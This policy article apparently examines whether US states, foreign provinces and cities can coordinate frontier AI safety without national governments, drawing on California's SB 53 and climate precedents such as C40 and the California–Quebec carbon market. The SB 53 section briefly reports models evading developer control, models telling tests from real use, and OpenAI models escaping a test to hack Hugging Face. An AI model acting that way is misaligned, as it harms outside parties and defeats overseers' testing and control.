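# Can states and cities coordinate frontier AI safety across borders without national governments?

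## What states and cities can agree to, and what AI safety would ask of them

States, provinces, regions, counties and cities practice subnational diplomacy when they deal with governments outside their own borders. In almost every country, only the national government can make treaties, so subnational governments use weaker tools: joint statements, memoranda, matching laws and, occasionally, a shared institution. They have used these tools most on climate change. California runs a carbon market with the Canadian province of Quebec, and mayors on several continents have set shared emission targets. A newer question is whether the same tools could bind the companies that build the most capable AI models.

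At the end of 2023, hardly any states or cities had tried to coordinate frontier AI safety across borders. Klaus and Polsky (2023), in *Subnational Practices in AI Policy*, a guide for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that a decade of growth in subnational diplomacy had not extended to AI. Most of the cities and states they looked at were working out how their own staff should use AI. Boston wrote guidelines for public servants, San José explored AI for traffic management, and Maine kept AI out of state business for at least six months. Klaus and Polsky described national governments as taking the lead on catastrophic risk.

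In the United States, California enacted a safety law for the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois passed their own. The Trump administration opposed separate state rules, but Congress passed no such safety law. Two proposals in Congress would have displaced the state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House plan from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. Congress then left for the midterm elections without acting. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who was forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI, told the Associated Press that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

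### What a frontier developer is

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses more precise, numerical thresholds. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. The act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and has the heaviest duties under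 the act.

Computing power is a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what legislators care about. A company can estimate it before training starts, but the measure can go out of date as better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. The act therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks too.

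SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, privacy and ordinary consumer harm, the subjects on which cities have done most of their AI work.

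### What a safety norm can contain

Much of what frontier developers do about these risks is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. A voluntary practice becomes an enforceable norm when a regulator or court can make developers follow it and penalise breaches.

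The lightest such norm is a duty to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when it finds one. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one. The framework must cover, among other things, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a thin framework can therefore comply in full. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point, because prescriptive rules can't keep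 up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, also supports starting with disclosure, because it produces the evidence that later, stricter rules would need.

A safety incident report is a developer's mandatory notice to a government that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or has escaped control. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require that someone has already come to harm or that a catastrophic risk has already materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke out of a test and into another company's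 computers without injuring anyone might fit none of the four. OpenAI's models did this in 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company then asked for a tougher version of the law, which it had opposed. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, asked officials to advise on a definition of an incident that includes a range of loss-of-control incidents.

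Under both these duties, the government learns only what the company chooses to write down. Outside audits address that weakness, but they have been harder to legislate. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the enacted version does not. A year later, California passed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent verifiers by 2028. One difficulty is paying for the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of one investigation at $400,000 and reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face hack using computing credits that OpenAI paid for. The other difficulty is technical. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so an evaluation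 can miss a dangerous capability, which makes an auditor's clean report less reliable.

Limits on training or release go further, because they restrict what a developer may do. A government might require evidence of safety before a model goes on sale, restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally, or set special conditions for publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists all three among the gaps in how Britain deals with frontier AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 release from the Governor of California, recommends that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without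 human input. It also recommends that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. None of these recommendations was law when the governor's office published them.

The last measure is the shutdown order, a command to stop running a model. In his September order, Newsom asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent body continually checking that it works. The November recommendations would require each company to develop a verified protocol for containing and shutting down its models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Commons committee also listed a "power to stop" among Britain's gaps, so a subnational government with that power would be ahead of at least one large national government.

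Governments need very different capabilities to enforce these norms. To enforce a duty to publish, an attorney general needs to do little more than check a company's website and file a case in court. Auditing requires scarce, expensive experts who understand the models and have access to them. A shutdown order works only as far as the state has power over the company or its machines.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

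Subnational governments that want to adopt any of these norms together have five main ways of doing it.

A joint statement announces a common position and lets each signatory decide whether to act on it. For example, Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York City launched the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in 2018. Klaus and Polsky reported that by late 2023 it had 50 member cities with a shared goal to "promote and defend digital rights".

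A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no legal obligation. In 2015 California and the German state of Baden-Württemberg launched the Under2 memorandum, in which regional governments set out goals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

Parallel legislation means that several jurisdictions pass matching laws separately, and each enforces its own. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are examples.

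Under a linkage, two jurisdictions keep their own rules but accept each other's permits, audits or certificates. California and Quebec do this with carbon permits, so a company in one can use a permit from the other. The AI equivalent would be a New York regulator accepting a report from an auditor certified by California.

An interstate compact is a contract between US states that binds them as law and sometimes needs the consent of Congress. New York and New Jersey made one in 1921 to create what is now the Port Authority, which runs bridges, tunnels and airports on both sides of the Hudson River.

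The ranking measures how firmly governments bind themselves to one another, not how firmly they bind companies. Parallel legislation puts real duties on developers, but no state in the group has promised the others anything, and each can amend or repeal its law alone. A compact could bind its members for decades but require them only to exchange information.

Cities have less room to act than states do, because a state can overrule them. SB 53 overrides any California city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco could sign a statement on the subject with Barcelona but could not turn it into a local ordinance.

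### Three kinds of border

An agreement between two states in the same country, such as California and New York, is subject to one constitution and one national legislature. Courts can enforce the compact or strike it down, and Congress can override both states' laws.

When the partner is a foreign state or province, as Quebec is for California, either country's national government may object. The US Constitution restricts what states may agree to with foreign powers, and courts can set aside state laws that intrude on foreign relations.

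Some agreements join a state to a foreign national government. In 2013, California signed a climate memorandum with China's National Development and Reform Commission, a central planning body. This is not coordination without national governments, since only the state's own national government is absent. If the arrangement works, the reason may be the powers of the foreign national agency that signed it. AI agreements are likely to raise the same problem. Klaus and Polsky pointed out that subnational governments do not enforce the European Union's AI Act, and European cities and regions had a largely consultative role in making it. An American state that looks to Europe for a partner with legal power over frontier developers will mostly find national or EU authorities.

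### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Climate agreements and AI laws differ in almost everything except their form. The same five questions can nevertheless be put to each.

1. Whom does it bind? A memorandum binds its signatories at most, and then only politically. A safety norm has to bind the developer.

2. Who checks? The answer may be the company itself, an auditor whom the company pays, a regulator, or nobody.

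3. What does a breach cost? SB 53 carries a civil penalty that California's attorney general can seek in court. For contrast, Sloan described the accord that President Trump and technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal and external reviews, but it is voluntary, and the president called it "morally binding".

4. How easily can a party leave? A city can stop attending meetings. A legislature can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote, whereas a state that wants to get out of a compact has to follow the compact's terms.

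5. Does the rule reach a developer with its headquarters elsewhere? California is in an unusual position here, since by the count in State of California's September order 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies have their base there. Almost every other state or province that wants a say over frontier models must regulate companies from outside its territory, usually by setting conditions for doing business with its residents. It then runs the risk of leakage, which is the movement of an activity to places where the rule does not apply. A developer can train a model in one jurisdiction, run it from a second and sell access in a third.

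## Climate pledges by regions and cities: the Under2 Coalition and C40

Subnational governments have made climate pledges for more than ten years, and these pledges are among the weakest agreements they can make. The Under2 Coalition is the largest network of states and regions to have made one, and C40 is a network of nearly 100 large cities. Neither can give orders to companies. C40 can suspend a member that falls short, while Under2 does nothing.

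### The Under2 memorandum

The idea for the Under2 Coalition came out of a July 2014 meeting in San Francisco between Jerry Brown, governor of California, and Franz Untersteller, environment minister of Baden-Württemberg. Brown, the German state's premier Winfried Kretschmann and ten other leaders signed the memorandum in May 2015, according to *Under2 Coalition* (2024), a history by Climate Group, the nonprofit that runs the secretariat. More than 100 states and regions had joined by the end of that year, when national governments adopted the Paris Agreement. California also has dozens of one-to-one memoranda with foreign governments, listed in *International Diplomacy* by the state's business office, GO-Biz, but the Under2 memorandum is a single text that any region can sign. Lagos signed it in June 2026, when TVC News' *Sanwo-Olu Signs MoU as Lagos Joins Global Climate Action Coalition*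 (2026) put the membership at more than 180 states and regions. They represent over 1.75 billion people in more than 40 countries, according to the Baden-Württemberg Ministry of the Environment's *Under2 Coalition*.

Signatories to the Under2 Coalition's *Under2 Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) promise rather little. The current goal is for the coalition as a whole to reach net zero by 2050, meaning that its members put no more greenhouse gas into the air than they remove. Each member is to get there "as soon as possible". Members choose their own path to 2030. They set interim targets, preferably at least a fair share of a 45% global cut from 2010 levels, and report them to the secretariat. Much of the rest is about sharing information, technology and ways of raising money, often only "to the extent feasible". The parties state that the memorandum is "neither a contract nor a treaty".

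Signatories that miss their targets remain members of the Under2 Coalition. In a May 2026 filing for UNFCCC's *Net-zero Recognition Framework*, a United Nations scheme that tracks how regions, cities and companies move from commitments to results, the coalition wrote that "there are no mechanisms for the removal of non-compliant signatories" (Under2 Coalition, 2026). It encourages members to disclose their data every year but does not require them to, and it does not mandate a particular method of counting emissions. It also acknowledged "reporting fatigue" among its less active members. The best figure it gave was that 73% of members have a transition plan, which sets out future cuts rather than cuts already made.

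### C40 and its membership standards

Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, brought together representatives of 18 cities in October 2005, three months after the G8 governments had failed to advance collective emission cuts. C40's anniversary book, *C40 at 20* (2026), explains that members do not negotiate with one another. The cities that want to move fastest go first, and the others copy what works. Members pay no fee but must meet the network's standards. Since its Deadline 2020 programme began in 2016, each has had to produce a climate plan consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. C40's *Paris to Belem* (2025) reports that 92 of the 97 members had one.

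Under C40's Participation Standards (2019), which took effect in January 2016, a city had to count its emissions, set a reduction target, write a plan and report every year. C40 gave a city ten points for setting a target, another ten for sending its mayor to the C40 summit, and up to 40 for taking part in webinars, workshops and exchange visits. None of the nine mandatory standards gave a city any points for reducing its emissions. The Leadership Standards for 2025–2030 are more closely tied to outcomes, because C40 now expects cities to be carrying out measures that will deliver their 2030 targets.

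C40 backed the 2016 standards with an enforcement policy. After 12 months of non-compliance, a city received a formal notice from the chair, and after another six months it became "inactive". It then lost access to C40's advisers and any funding that came through the network, had to pay its own way to workshops, and could not vote for the steering committee. After a year, the committee had to reinstate the city or end its membership, though an expelled city could reapply at any time.

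C40 has used this power, and at least nine cities have lost their standing since 2022. Karachi became inactive that year and regained its status in January 2025, according to Dawn's *Karachi's status as C40 city restored* (2025). Its inactive period was far longer than the one year in the 2016 policy, and C40 restored its status before it had met all the criteria. C40's April 2025 list marks Abidjan, Amsterdam, Houston and Santiago as inactive. Abidjan and Amsterdam were active again by the November 2025 list. The May 2026 list shows Santiago as active again, but Dar es Salaam, Delhi, Durban and Vancouver as inactive.

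Houston is missing from the May 2026 list. C40 gave no reason there, so the city may have left or been expelled. Four of the nine suspended cities have come back, which suggests that those four value membership enough to complete the paperwork. The sanction is mild, however, and it penalizes a city government for neglecting its duties to the network without penalizing companies that pollute in the city.

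### Whether emissions fell

C40 says that 73% of the member cities for which it has data have passed their peak in emissions, and that emissions per person across its cities have fallen by 11.5% since 2015, compared with a 1.5% rise at national level. The *CHAMP Policy brief* (2025) from the Global Covenant of Mayors, a much larger city network, found falling emissions in 61% of 1,056 cities that had reported more than one inventory (a count of a city's emissions in a given year) since 2015. These figures don't show whether cities kept their pledges, since a city can be past its peak and still be far behind its target.

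The best-known test of whether cities keep their climate pledges is Hsu and colleagues' *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation* (2020). It covers members of the EU Covenant of Mayors, who pledged to go further than the European Union's own target of a 20% cut in emissions by 2020. For the 1,066 cities with enough data, the researchers calculated how fast each had reduced its emissions and projected that rate to 2020. Their summary for Carbon Brief, *Are European cities delivering on their climate commitments?* (2020), reports an average pledge of 24% and an average reduction of about 15% so far. About 60% of the cities were on track.

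Cities with more ambitious targets, above the median of 21%, reduced their yearly emissions per person by about half a percentage point less than the others. A high share of cities can therefore be on track partly because many of them chose easy targets.

The 60% figure also excludes most signatories. Covenant members are supposed to submit a progress report every two years, but only about 11% of more than 9,000 signatories had supplied both a baseline and a later inventory, the minimum needed to measure progress. Only about 640 cities, or 7% of all signatories, were therefore known to be on track. The other signatories' reports did not show how well they had done.

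Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting European cities' climate mitigation performance using machine learning*, tried to fill this gap. They trained a model on the emissions inventories of about 6,000 cities, using data available everywhere, such as population and estimates of carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. They then used it to estimate yearly emissions from 2001 to 2018 for more than 90,000 European municipalities, including those that had never reported emissions or never joined the covenant. They estimated that 52% of covenant cities had likely met their 2020 targets.

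Emissions per person fell by an average of 1.3% a year in covenant cities that had reported at least one inventory. In cities that had signed but reported nothing, they rose by 0.2% a year, about the same as in municipalities outside the covenant, so signing alone made no visible difference.

Estimates like these are only as accurate as the emissions inventories they use, and some of those are plainly wrong. Lyon's inventory implied emissions of less than 0.05 tonnes of carbon dioxide per resident, when the French average was 5.4 tonnes. Covenant inventories also leave out industrial plants covered by the EU's carbon market.

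For the most recent pledges, researchers can mostly assess only what was promised. In *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) tracked 712 regions and 1,186 cities and found net-zero targets in 216 of the regions and 337 of the cities. They then checked these pledges for basic elements such as an interim target, coverage of all emissions, openness about the use of carbon credits, and regular progress reports. Only 14 of the regions with targets (6.5%) and 13 of the cities with targets (4%) met the minimum. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford noted that the share for regions had risen from 3.5% a year earlier, while the share for cities had not changed. A region could fail this test and still cut its emissions quickly, or pass it without cutting them, so these shares don't show how many governments are on track.

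### Whether the pledge was the cause

Even perfect inventories would not show why emissions fell. National policy, rather than the pledge, is one possible explanation. In the 2020 analysis, 81% of Spanish cities and 80% of British cities were on track, compared with fewer than 10% in Germany and Belgium. All had signed the same covenant, so the pledge can't explain the difference. Hsu and her co-authors found that cities did better where national emissions were falling faster. They also found that 432 of the 1,066 cities had cut emissions faster than their countries, and took this as evidence that cities' own efforts make a difference. This is weak evidence, because some cities would beat their national average even without a network.

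The other explanation is that the cities that join differ from those that don't. Covenant members in the 2022 study had more than 30,000 inhabitants on average, while municipalities outside it had about 4,400. Larger and richer cities tend to have more ambitious climate plans anyway, and a city with enough staff to compile an emissions inventory probably also has enough to carry out projects such as insulating schools. To better isolate the covenant's effect, the researchers compared trends before and after each city joined, controlling for income and population density. Each additional year of membership was associated with yearly growth in emissions per person that was about 0.16 percentage points lower. They called the effect slight and said they could not isolate the covenant as its cause. In Britain and the Netherlands, members appeared to do worse than other municipalities. The researchers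 noted that Britain requires local climate plans, so cities outside the covenant may have been cutting emissions to comply with national rules.

### The case for the networks

Supporters of these networks claim that members learn from one another and act sooner than they would alone. Oslo, for example, pioneered climate budgeting, in which a city builds its emission targets into its ordinary budget, and C40 then piloted the method with 12 cities. More than 20 C40 cities have created or are planning clean air zones like London's. In 2017 a group of mayors pledged to buy only zero-emission buses from 2025, and C40 now counts 31 cities that do. A bus pledge is easier to keep than a citywide emission target because the city buys the buses itself.

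The networks also make it easier for governments with few experts or little money to act. Climate Group's *Under2 Coalition marks a decade of subnational climate leadership with new report* (2025) says the coalition raised $18 million for training and peer learning, including $1.5 million to support 53 regions in emerging and developing economies. C40's finance facility has supported 38 projects. Three quarters of C40's members say they acted faster because they belonged to it, but they were reporting to their own network. Outside researchers have found something similar for the quality of targets. NewClimate Institute's *Regional governments key to next round of national carbon-cutting plans* reports that members of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, do better than non-members on key elements of good practice. Here too, the difference may arise because keener governments are more likely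 to join.

The supporters' most ambitious claim is that networks can sustain climate policy when a national government abandons it. The United States has tested this claim twice. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance, a group of states that committed to pursuing the agreement's goals themselves. Climate Mayors, a network of American city leaders, grew from roughly 80 members to about 470 by the time Trump left office, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *As cities struggle to meet climate goals, Houston aims for lead role*. America Is All In, a wider coalition of states, cities, businesses and other institutions, followed in 2021.

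C40 reports that after both US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg stepped in to ensure that the country's funding and reporting obligations to the UN climate secretariat were met. The Climate Registry's *Global Climate Leadership in an Era of National Retreat* describes how the organisation took delegations of American states and cities to the UN talks. Foreign officials continued to engage with American states after the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. *As Trump undermines America's alliances and energy security* (Governor of California, 2026) recounts that the EU's climate commissioner appeared with Governor Newsom at an America Is All In event in New York that September.

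So American states and cities kept up their contacts abroad, and private money helped fill a gap left by the national government. Crediting the coalitions with lower emissions is much harder. California's 2006 law limiting greenhouse gases did not depend on the Paris Agreement or any alliance of governors. States that join a climate alliance probably already have climate policies, so comparing them with other states has the same problem as the European studies. Enthusiasm can also fade, and in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Climate Mayors counted nearly 350 members, well below its earlier peak.

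Houston's mayor once chaired Climate Mayors. When the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, city leaders said they would keep pursuing their climate goals, according to Hoodline's *Houston Doubles Down on Paris Climate Goals as Trump Bows Out* (2026). By then, C40 had listed Houston as inactive for at least nine months.

### Pledges by governments and duties on companies

Most of the emissions that a city promises to cut come from businesses, drivers and households, who did not sign the pledge. Houston's climate plan deals mainly with the city's own vehicles and buildings and puts no requirements on private firms or residents, as Texas Scorecard's *Houston Maintains Climate Action Plan Despite US Exit From Paris Agreement* points out. Cities that did change private behaviour used their own legal powers. London restricts high-emission vehicles, and New York made commercial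 building owners disclose energy use. C40 helped spread such ideas, but each city had to make and enforce its own rules.

A city can also drop the rule. In November 2025, Vancouver joined two more C40 programmes, and its mayor praised the network in the City of Vancouver's *Vancouver Joins Global Initiatives to Address Extreme Heat and Build Climate-Resilient Communities*. Six months later, its council voted to remove local building and energy rules that, according to the City of Vancouver's *Mayor Ken Sim Delivers Affordability-Focused Reforms to Lower Housing and Energy Costs* (2026), would have raised costs for residents and businesses. C40 listed the city as inactive that month. The vote probably wasn't the reason, since C40 suspends a city only after 12 months of falling short, but the network had no way to stop the vote. A similar pledge on frontier AI would not change any developer's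 duties until a signatory passed its own law, and a government that never passed one would risk, at most, losing its place in the network.

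## The carbon market shared by California and Quebec

Unlike the Under2 and C40 pledges, the carbon market that California shares with Quebec costs companies money. Refineries, cement plants and fuel suppliers on both sides of the border must give their government a permit for each metric ton of greenhouse gas they are responsible for. A permit cost US$32.88 (C$46.99) in the November 2026 auction, according to the Quebec Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). Companies pay because each government passed its own regulation and then accepted the other's permits, without a treaty or a common court.

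### How two regulations became one market

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions and creates a matching number of permits, called allowances, each covering one metric ton of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. California creates fewer allowances each year, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. Companies get some allowances free and buy others at auction or from one another. A company that can avoid a ton of emissions for $20 will do that rather than pay $33 for an allowance, while a company whose cheapest cut costs $100 per ton will buy an allowance.

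California and Quebec each started with their own law. California's legislature authorized a carbon market in 2006, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air and climate regulator, adopted the regulation for it in October 2011. Quebec adopted its own regulation that December. The two regulations were similar from the start because both followed a design from the Western Climate Initiative, a group of US states and Canadian provinces that wanted a regional market.

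California and Quebec also each had to satisfy domestic law before linking. The California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec sign agreement with Washington* lists the findings a California governor must make about any partner. The partner's rules must be at least as strict as California's. California must remain able to enforce its own climate laws as far as the law permits, and either California or the partner must enforce the rules that apply. The link must not expose the state to significant liability. Governor Jerry Brown made these findings for Quebec in April 2013. Quebec's law required a signed agreement before the government could adopt regulations to carry it out, and the two governments signed one that September.

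For companies, the important step was a change in the regulations, which put the link between the two markets into effect on January 1, 2014. IVN's *California and Quebec Unite in a Growing Carbon Market* (2013) listed refineries, food processors and cement plants among the Californian facilities that could then use Quebec's permits.

The governments then combined their auctions. At the 49th joint auction, in November 2026, buyers bought 49.4 million allowances for current use and 6.5 million that they can't use before 2029. The sale was worth about US$1.8 billion, and roughly an eighth of that went to Quebec.

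WCI, Inc., a nonprofit company formed in October 2011, provides the market's shared administrative and technical services, including the auction platform and an electronic registry that shows who holds each allowance. Both work in English and French and in US and Canadian dollars. Under its funding agreement with Quebec, the company's only source of money is contributions from the member governments. It does not write the market's rules or fine anyone who breaks them.

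### A California refinery with allowances from Quebec

Suppose a refinery near Los Angeles has to account for one million tons of emissions. It already holds 700,000 Californian allowances and buys 300,000 from Quebec at the November price, for about $9.9 million. (Refineries receive some allowances free, which this example ignores.)

The refinery reports its emissions to CARB each year, and a verifier checks the report. CARB accredits the verifier, but the refinery hires and pays it. By the deadline, the refinery must hand over a million allowances. CARB accepts the 300,000 from Quebec because California's regulation requires it to. No official from Quebec inspects the refinery, and Quebec has no power to fine it.

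If the refinery is 10,000 allowances short, California's regulation requires it to hand in four for each one missing, or 40,000 in total. At the November price, those would cost about $1.3 million instead of $329,000. If the refinery still doesn't comply, the state can seek civil penalties, and each missing allowance can count as a separate violation. The California Air Resources Board's *CARB adopts updates to California's Cap-and Invest Program to support affordability* reports nearly 100% compliance over 13 years.

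A cement plant in Quebec is regulated by the provincial government. The California and Quebec regulators tell each other about investigations, penalties, and any allowances that either of them should not have issued.

The refinery's purchase could also lead both governments to claim the same emissions reduction, if companies in Quebec cut their emissions and sold the allowances they no longer needed. The California Air Resources Board's *Agreement on the Harmonization and Integration of Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2017), which replaced the 2013 text, therefore commits the parties to a method that credits each reduction to only one of them.

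### What the agreement requires

Under the agreement that the California Air Resources Board and Quebec signed in 2013, the two programs fit together "by means of regulations adopted by each Party". The parties "shall consult each other regularly and constructively" and discuss proposed changes. If they disagree, their staff try to settle the matter first, then a committee with one official from each side, and then other officials if necessary. The agreement provides for no tribunal or penalty.

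The 2013 agreement required a party to give "12 months prior written notice" before withdrawing. The 2017 version, written to admit Ontario, requires only that a party "endeavour to give 12 months notice". It also preserves each party's "sovereign right and authority to adopt, maintain, modify, repeal or revoke" its own rules. Under another article, the agreement does not change existing laws or commit any party to pass new ones.

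California's regulation, not the agreement, requires companies in the state to turn in allowances. If the agreement ended, the refinery would still owe California a million allowances, and CARB would still accept Quebec's until California amended the regulation. The refinery would owe nothing if California repealed the regulation, regardless of the agreement.

The agreement is still useful, because the shared market could break if the two regulators changed their auction rules without warning each other. But consultation gives the smaller partner limited protection. California supplies most of the allowances, so its decisions affect the common price much more than Quebec's do. When CARB approved more support for industry in May 2026, including free allowances, Quebec had a right to be consulted but no veto.

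### Who stayed and who left

The governors of Arizona, California, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington founded the Western Climate Initiative in February 2007 and aimed to have a market running by January 2012. Montana, Utah and four Canadian provinces joined them. The accord did not limit any company's emissions until a member passed its own rules, and most members never put a market into operation. By the end of 2011, six of the seven states had left. *Linking the California and Québec Emissions Trading Schemes* (Vaiciulis and Fluker, 2013) describes California as the only US member.

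Ontario got much further. It started its own market in January 2017, and that September its allowances sold for C$18.56, close to the C$18.74 price at the previous California–Quebec auction, according to Torys' *Ontario's Cap and Trade Agreement with Québec and California* (2017). It joined the shared market on January 1, 2018. Voters elected a new government that June, and the province withdrew almost immediately. The book chapter *Enforcement and Withdrawal* records that Ontario took part in the joint auction in May and that California and Quebec held the August auction without it.

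California and Quebec quickly blocked transfers between Ontario's accounts and their own, so companies in Ontario could not sell allowances they no longer needed. Companies in California and Quebec could still use the Ontario allowances they already held. Ontario's legislature cancelled the allowances left in Ontario's accounts, offered compensation only in limited cases and restricted lawsuits. The American company Koch had spent about US$30 million on allowances at the May auction and could not move them out in time. It brought an arbitration claim against Canada under the North American trade agreement, but the tribunal dismissed it in 2024 for lack of jurisdiction.

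Companies that held allowances therefore bore most of the cost of Ontario's exit, and Ontario paid its former partners no penalty. *Enforcement and Withdrawal under the California-Quebec (and not Ontario) Cap-and-Trade Linkage Agreement*, an earlier version of the same study, finds that enforcement against companies is relatively robust but that a government's freedom to leave "without consequence" undermines it. The market still survived, because the Californian and Quebec regulations did not depend on Ontario's.

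The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which northeastern states limit carbon dioxide from power plants, has a similar structure. Each state adopts its own rule from a common model, and the states hold joint auctions. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 under Governor Chris Christie and returned in 2020 under his successor, Phil Murphy. Virginia left at the end of 2023, after a state board repealed its regulation. In 2024, a state court ruled that the board had no power to do this because the legislature had made participation law. Pennsylvania adopted a rule in 2022, but lawsuits kept it from ever joining an auction. Governor Josh Shapiro then signed a budget deal that took the state out. He said he wanted to move past the fight and focus on energy costs, according to *Newsom’s climate rules bend to gas price politics* (2026).

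None of the three owed the other states a penalty for leaving. Any delay came from their own state's law. The remaining members carried on, and their allowances have not become cheap. Welborn (2026) reports in *Sounds Sketchy*, a piece for the conservative site HotAir, that the September 2026 auction cleared at $37.65. That initiative counts in short tons, so the price is about $41.50 per metric ton, well above California's.

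California's market has a firmer legal basis than a governor's signature, because the legislature extended it by a two-thirds vote in 2017 and did so again in 2025. The latest extension runs through 2045 and renames the program "Cap-and-Invest" (Greenberg Traurig, *AB 1207 and SB 840*, 2025). Elections still matter, though. During the 2026 campaign for governor, the candidate Steve Hilton told CalMatters that he would move to suspend the market (*California’s Carbon Market Changed This Year*, 2026, reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost).

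Washington State, one of the six that left in 2011, is close to joining the shared market. It passed a cap-and-invest law in 2021 and started auctions in 2023, and its voters rejected a repeal in 2024. On June 25, 2026, it signed a linkage agreement with California and Quebec, according to ICAP's *Washington, California, and Québec sign agreement to link carbon markets* (2026). On September 23, the Washington Governor's Office announced in *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps* (2026) that Washington had finished its rules and that Newsom had made the findings California law requires. CARB and Quebec still had to change their regulations. All three governments expected a joint market in 2027.

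Washington mainly hopes that linking will give it a lower and steadier carbon price. Its average auction price was $54.86 in 2023, $31.46 in 2024 and $60.92 in 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cap-and-Invest Linkage Criteria* (2026). The California–Quebec market is about six times larger than Washington's, so the department expects it to largely set the common price. The department modelled emissions to 2030 and found that linking would change the total across the three jurisdictions by less than 0.5%. Lower prices would save businesses money, but the department also projects less auction revenue for Washington.

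The department describes the new agreement as non-binding. The March 2026 draft would make leaving a little easier (Argus Media, *Wash., WCI lay out carbon market linkage plan*, 2026). A party would have to give only 30 days' notice before the next joint auction, but it would still have to wait until the end of a compliance period, the span of years for which companies settle their emissions. The draft would also let the other parties continue if a court ruled that one could not take part. Such a ruling is a real risk, since the US government sued California over its agreement with Quebec in October 2019 (*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*).

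### Price, offsets and leakage

The cap covers about 80% of California's emissions, but many critics think the price is too low to change what emitters do. CalMatters reported in October 2026 that recent auctions had cleared at the state's minimum price, and that California's Legislative Analyst expected the May 2026 rule changes to roughly halve yearly auction revenue. The changes set aside free allowances worth up to $4 billion for polluters that promise to invest in cutting emissions. Katie Valenzuela, a consultant who once co-chaired a committee advising the state on the market, told CalMatters that the changes guarantee California will miss its 2030 target. Canary Media's *California cap-and-invest proposal would threaten state climate goals* described the same danger before the vote and noted that CARB denied it.

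CARB replies that it also removed 118 million allowances from future budgets, so that the cap falls by 11% a year for the rest of the decade. Meredith Fowlie, an economist at Berkeley, told CalMatters that the program is not optimal but does its basic job of pricing emissions and raising money. The price has also risen. Argus assessed Californian allowances at about $28 to $29 in early March 2026, $4 or $5 below the November auction price. The Californian price was still less than half the $74 that Argus gave for Washington's allowances in March. Near-perfect compliance is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because companies obey a rule more readily when complying is cheap.

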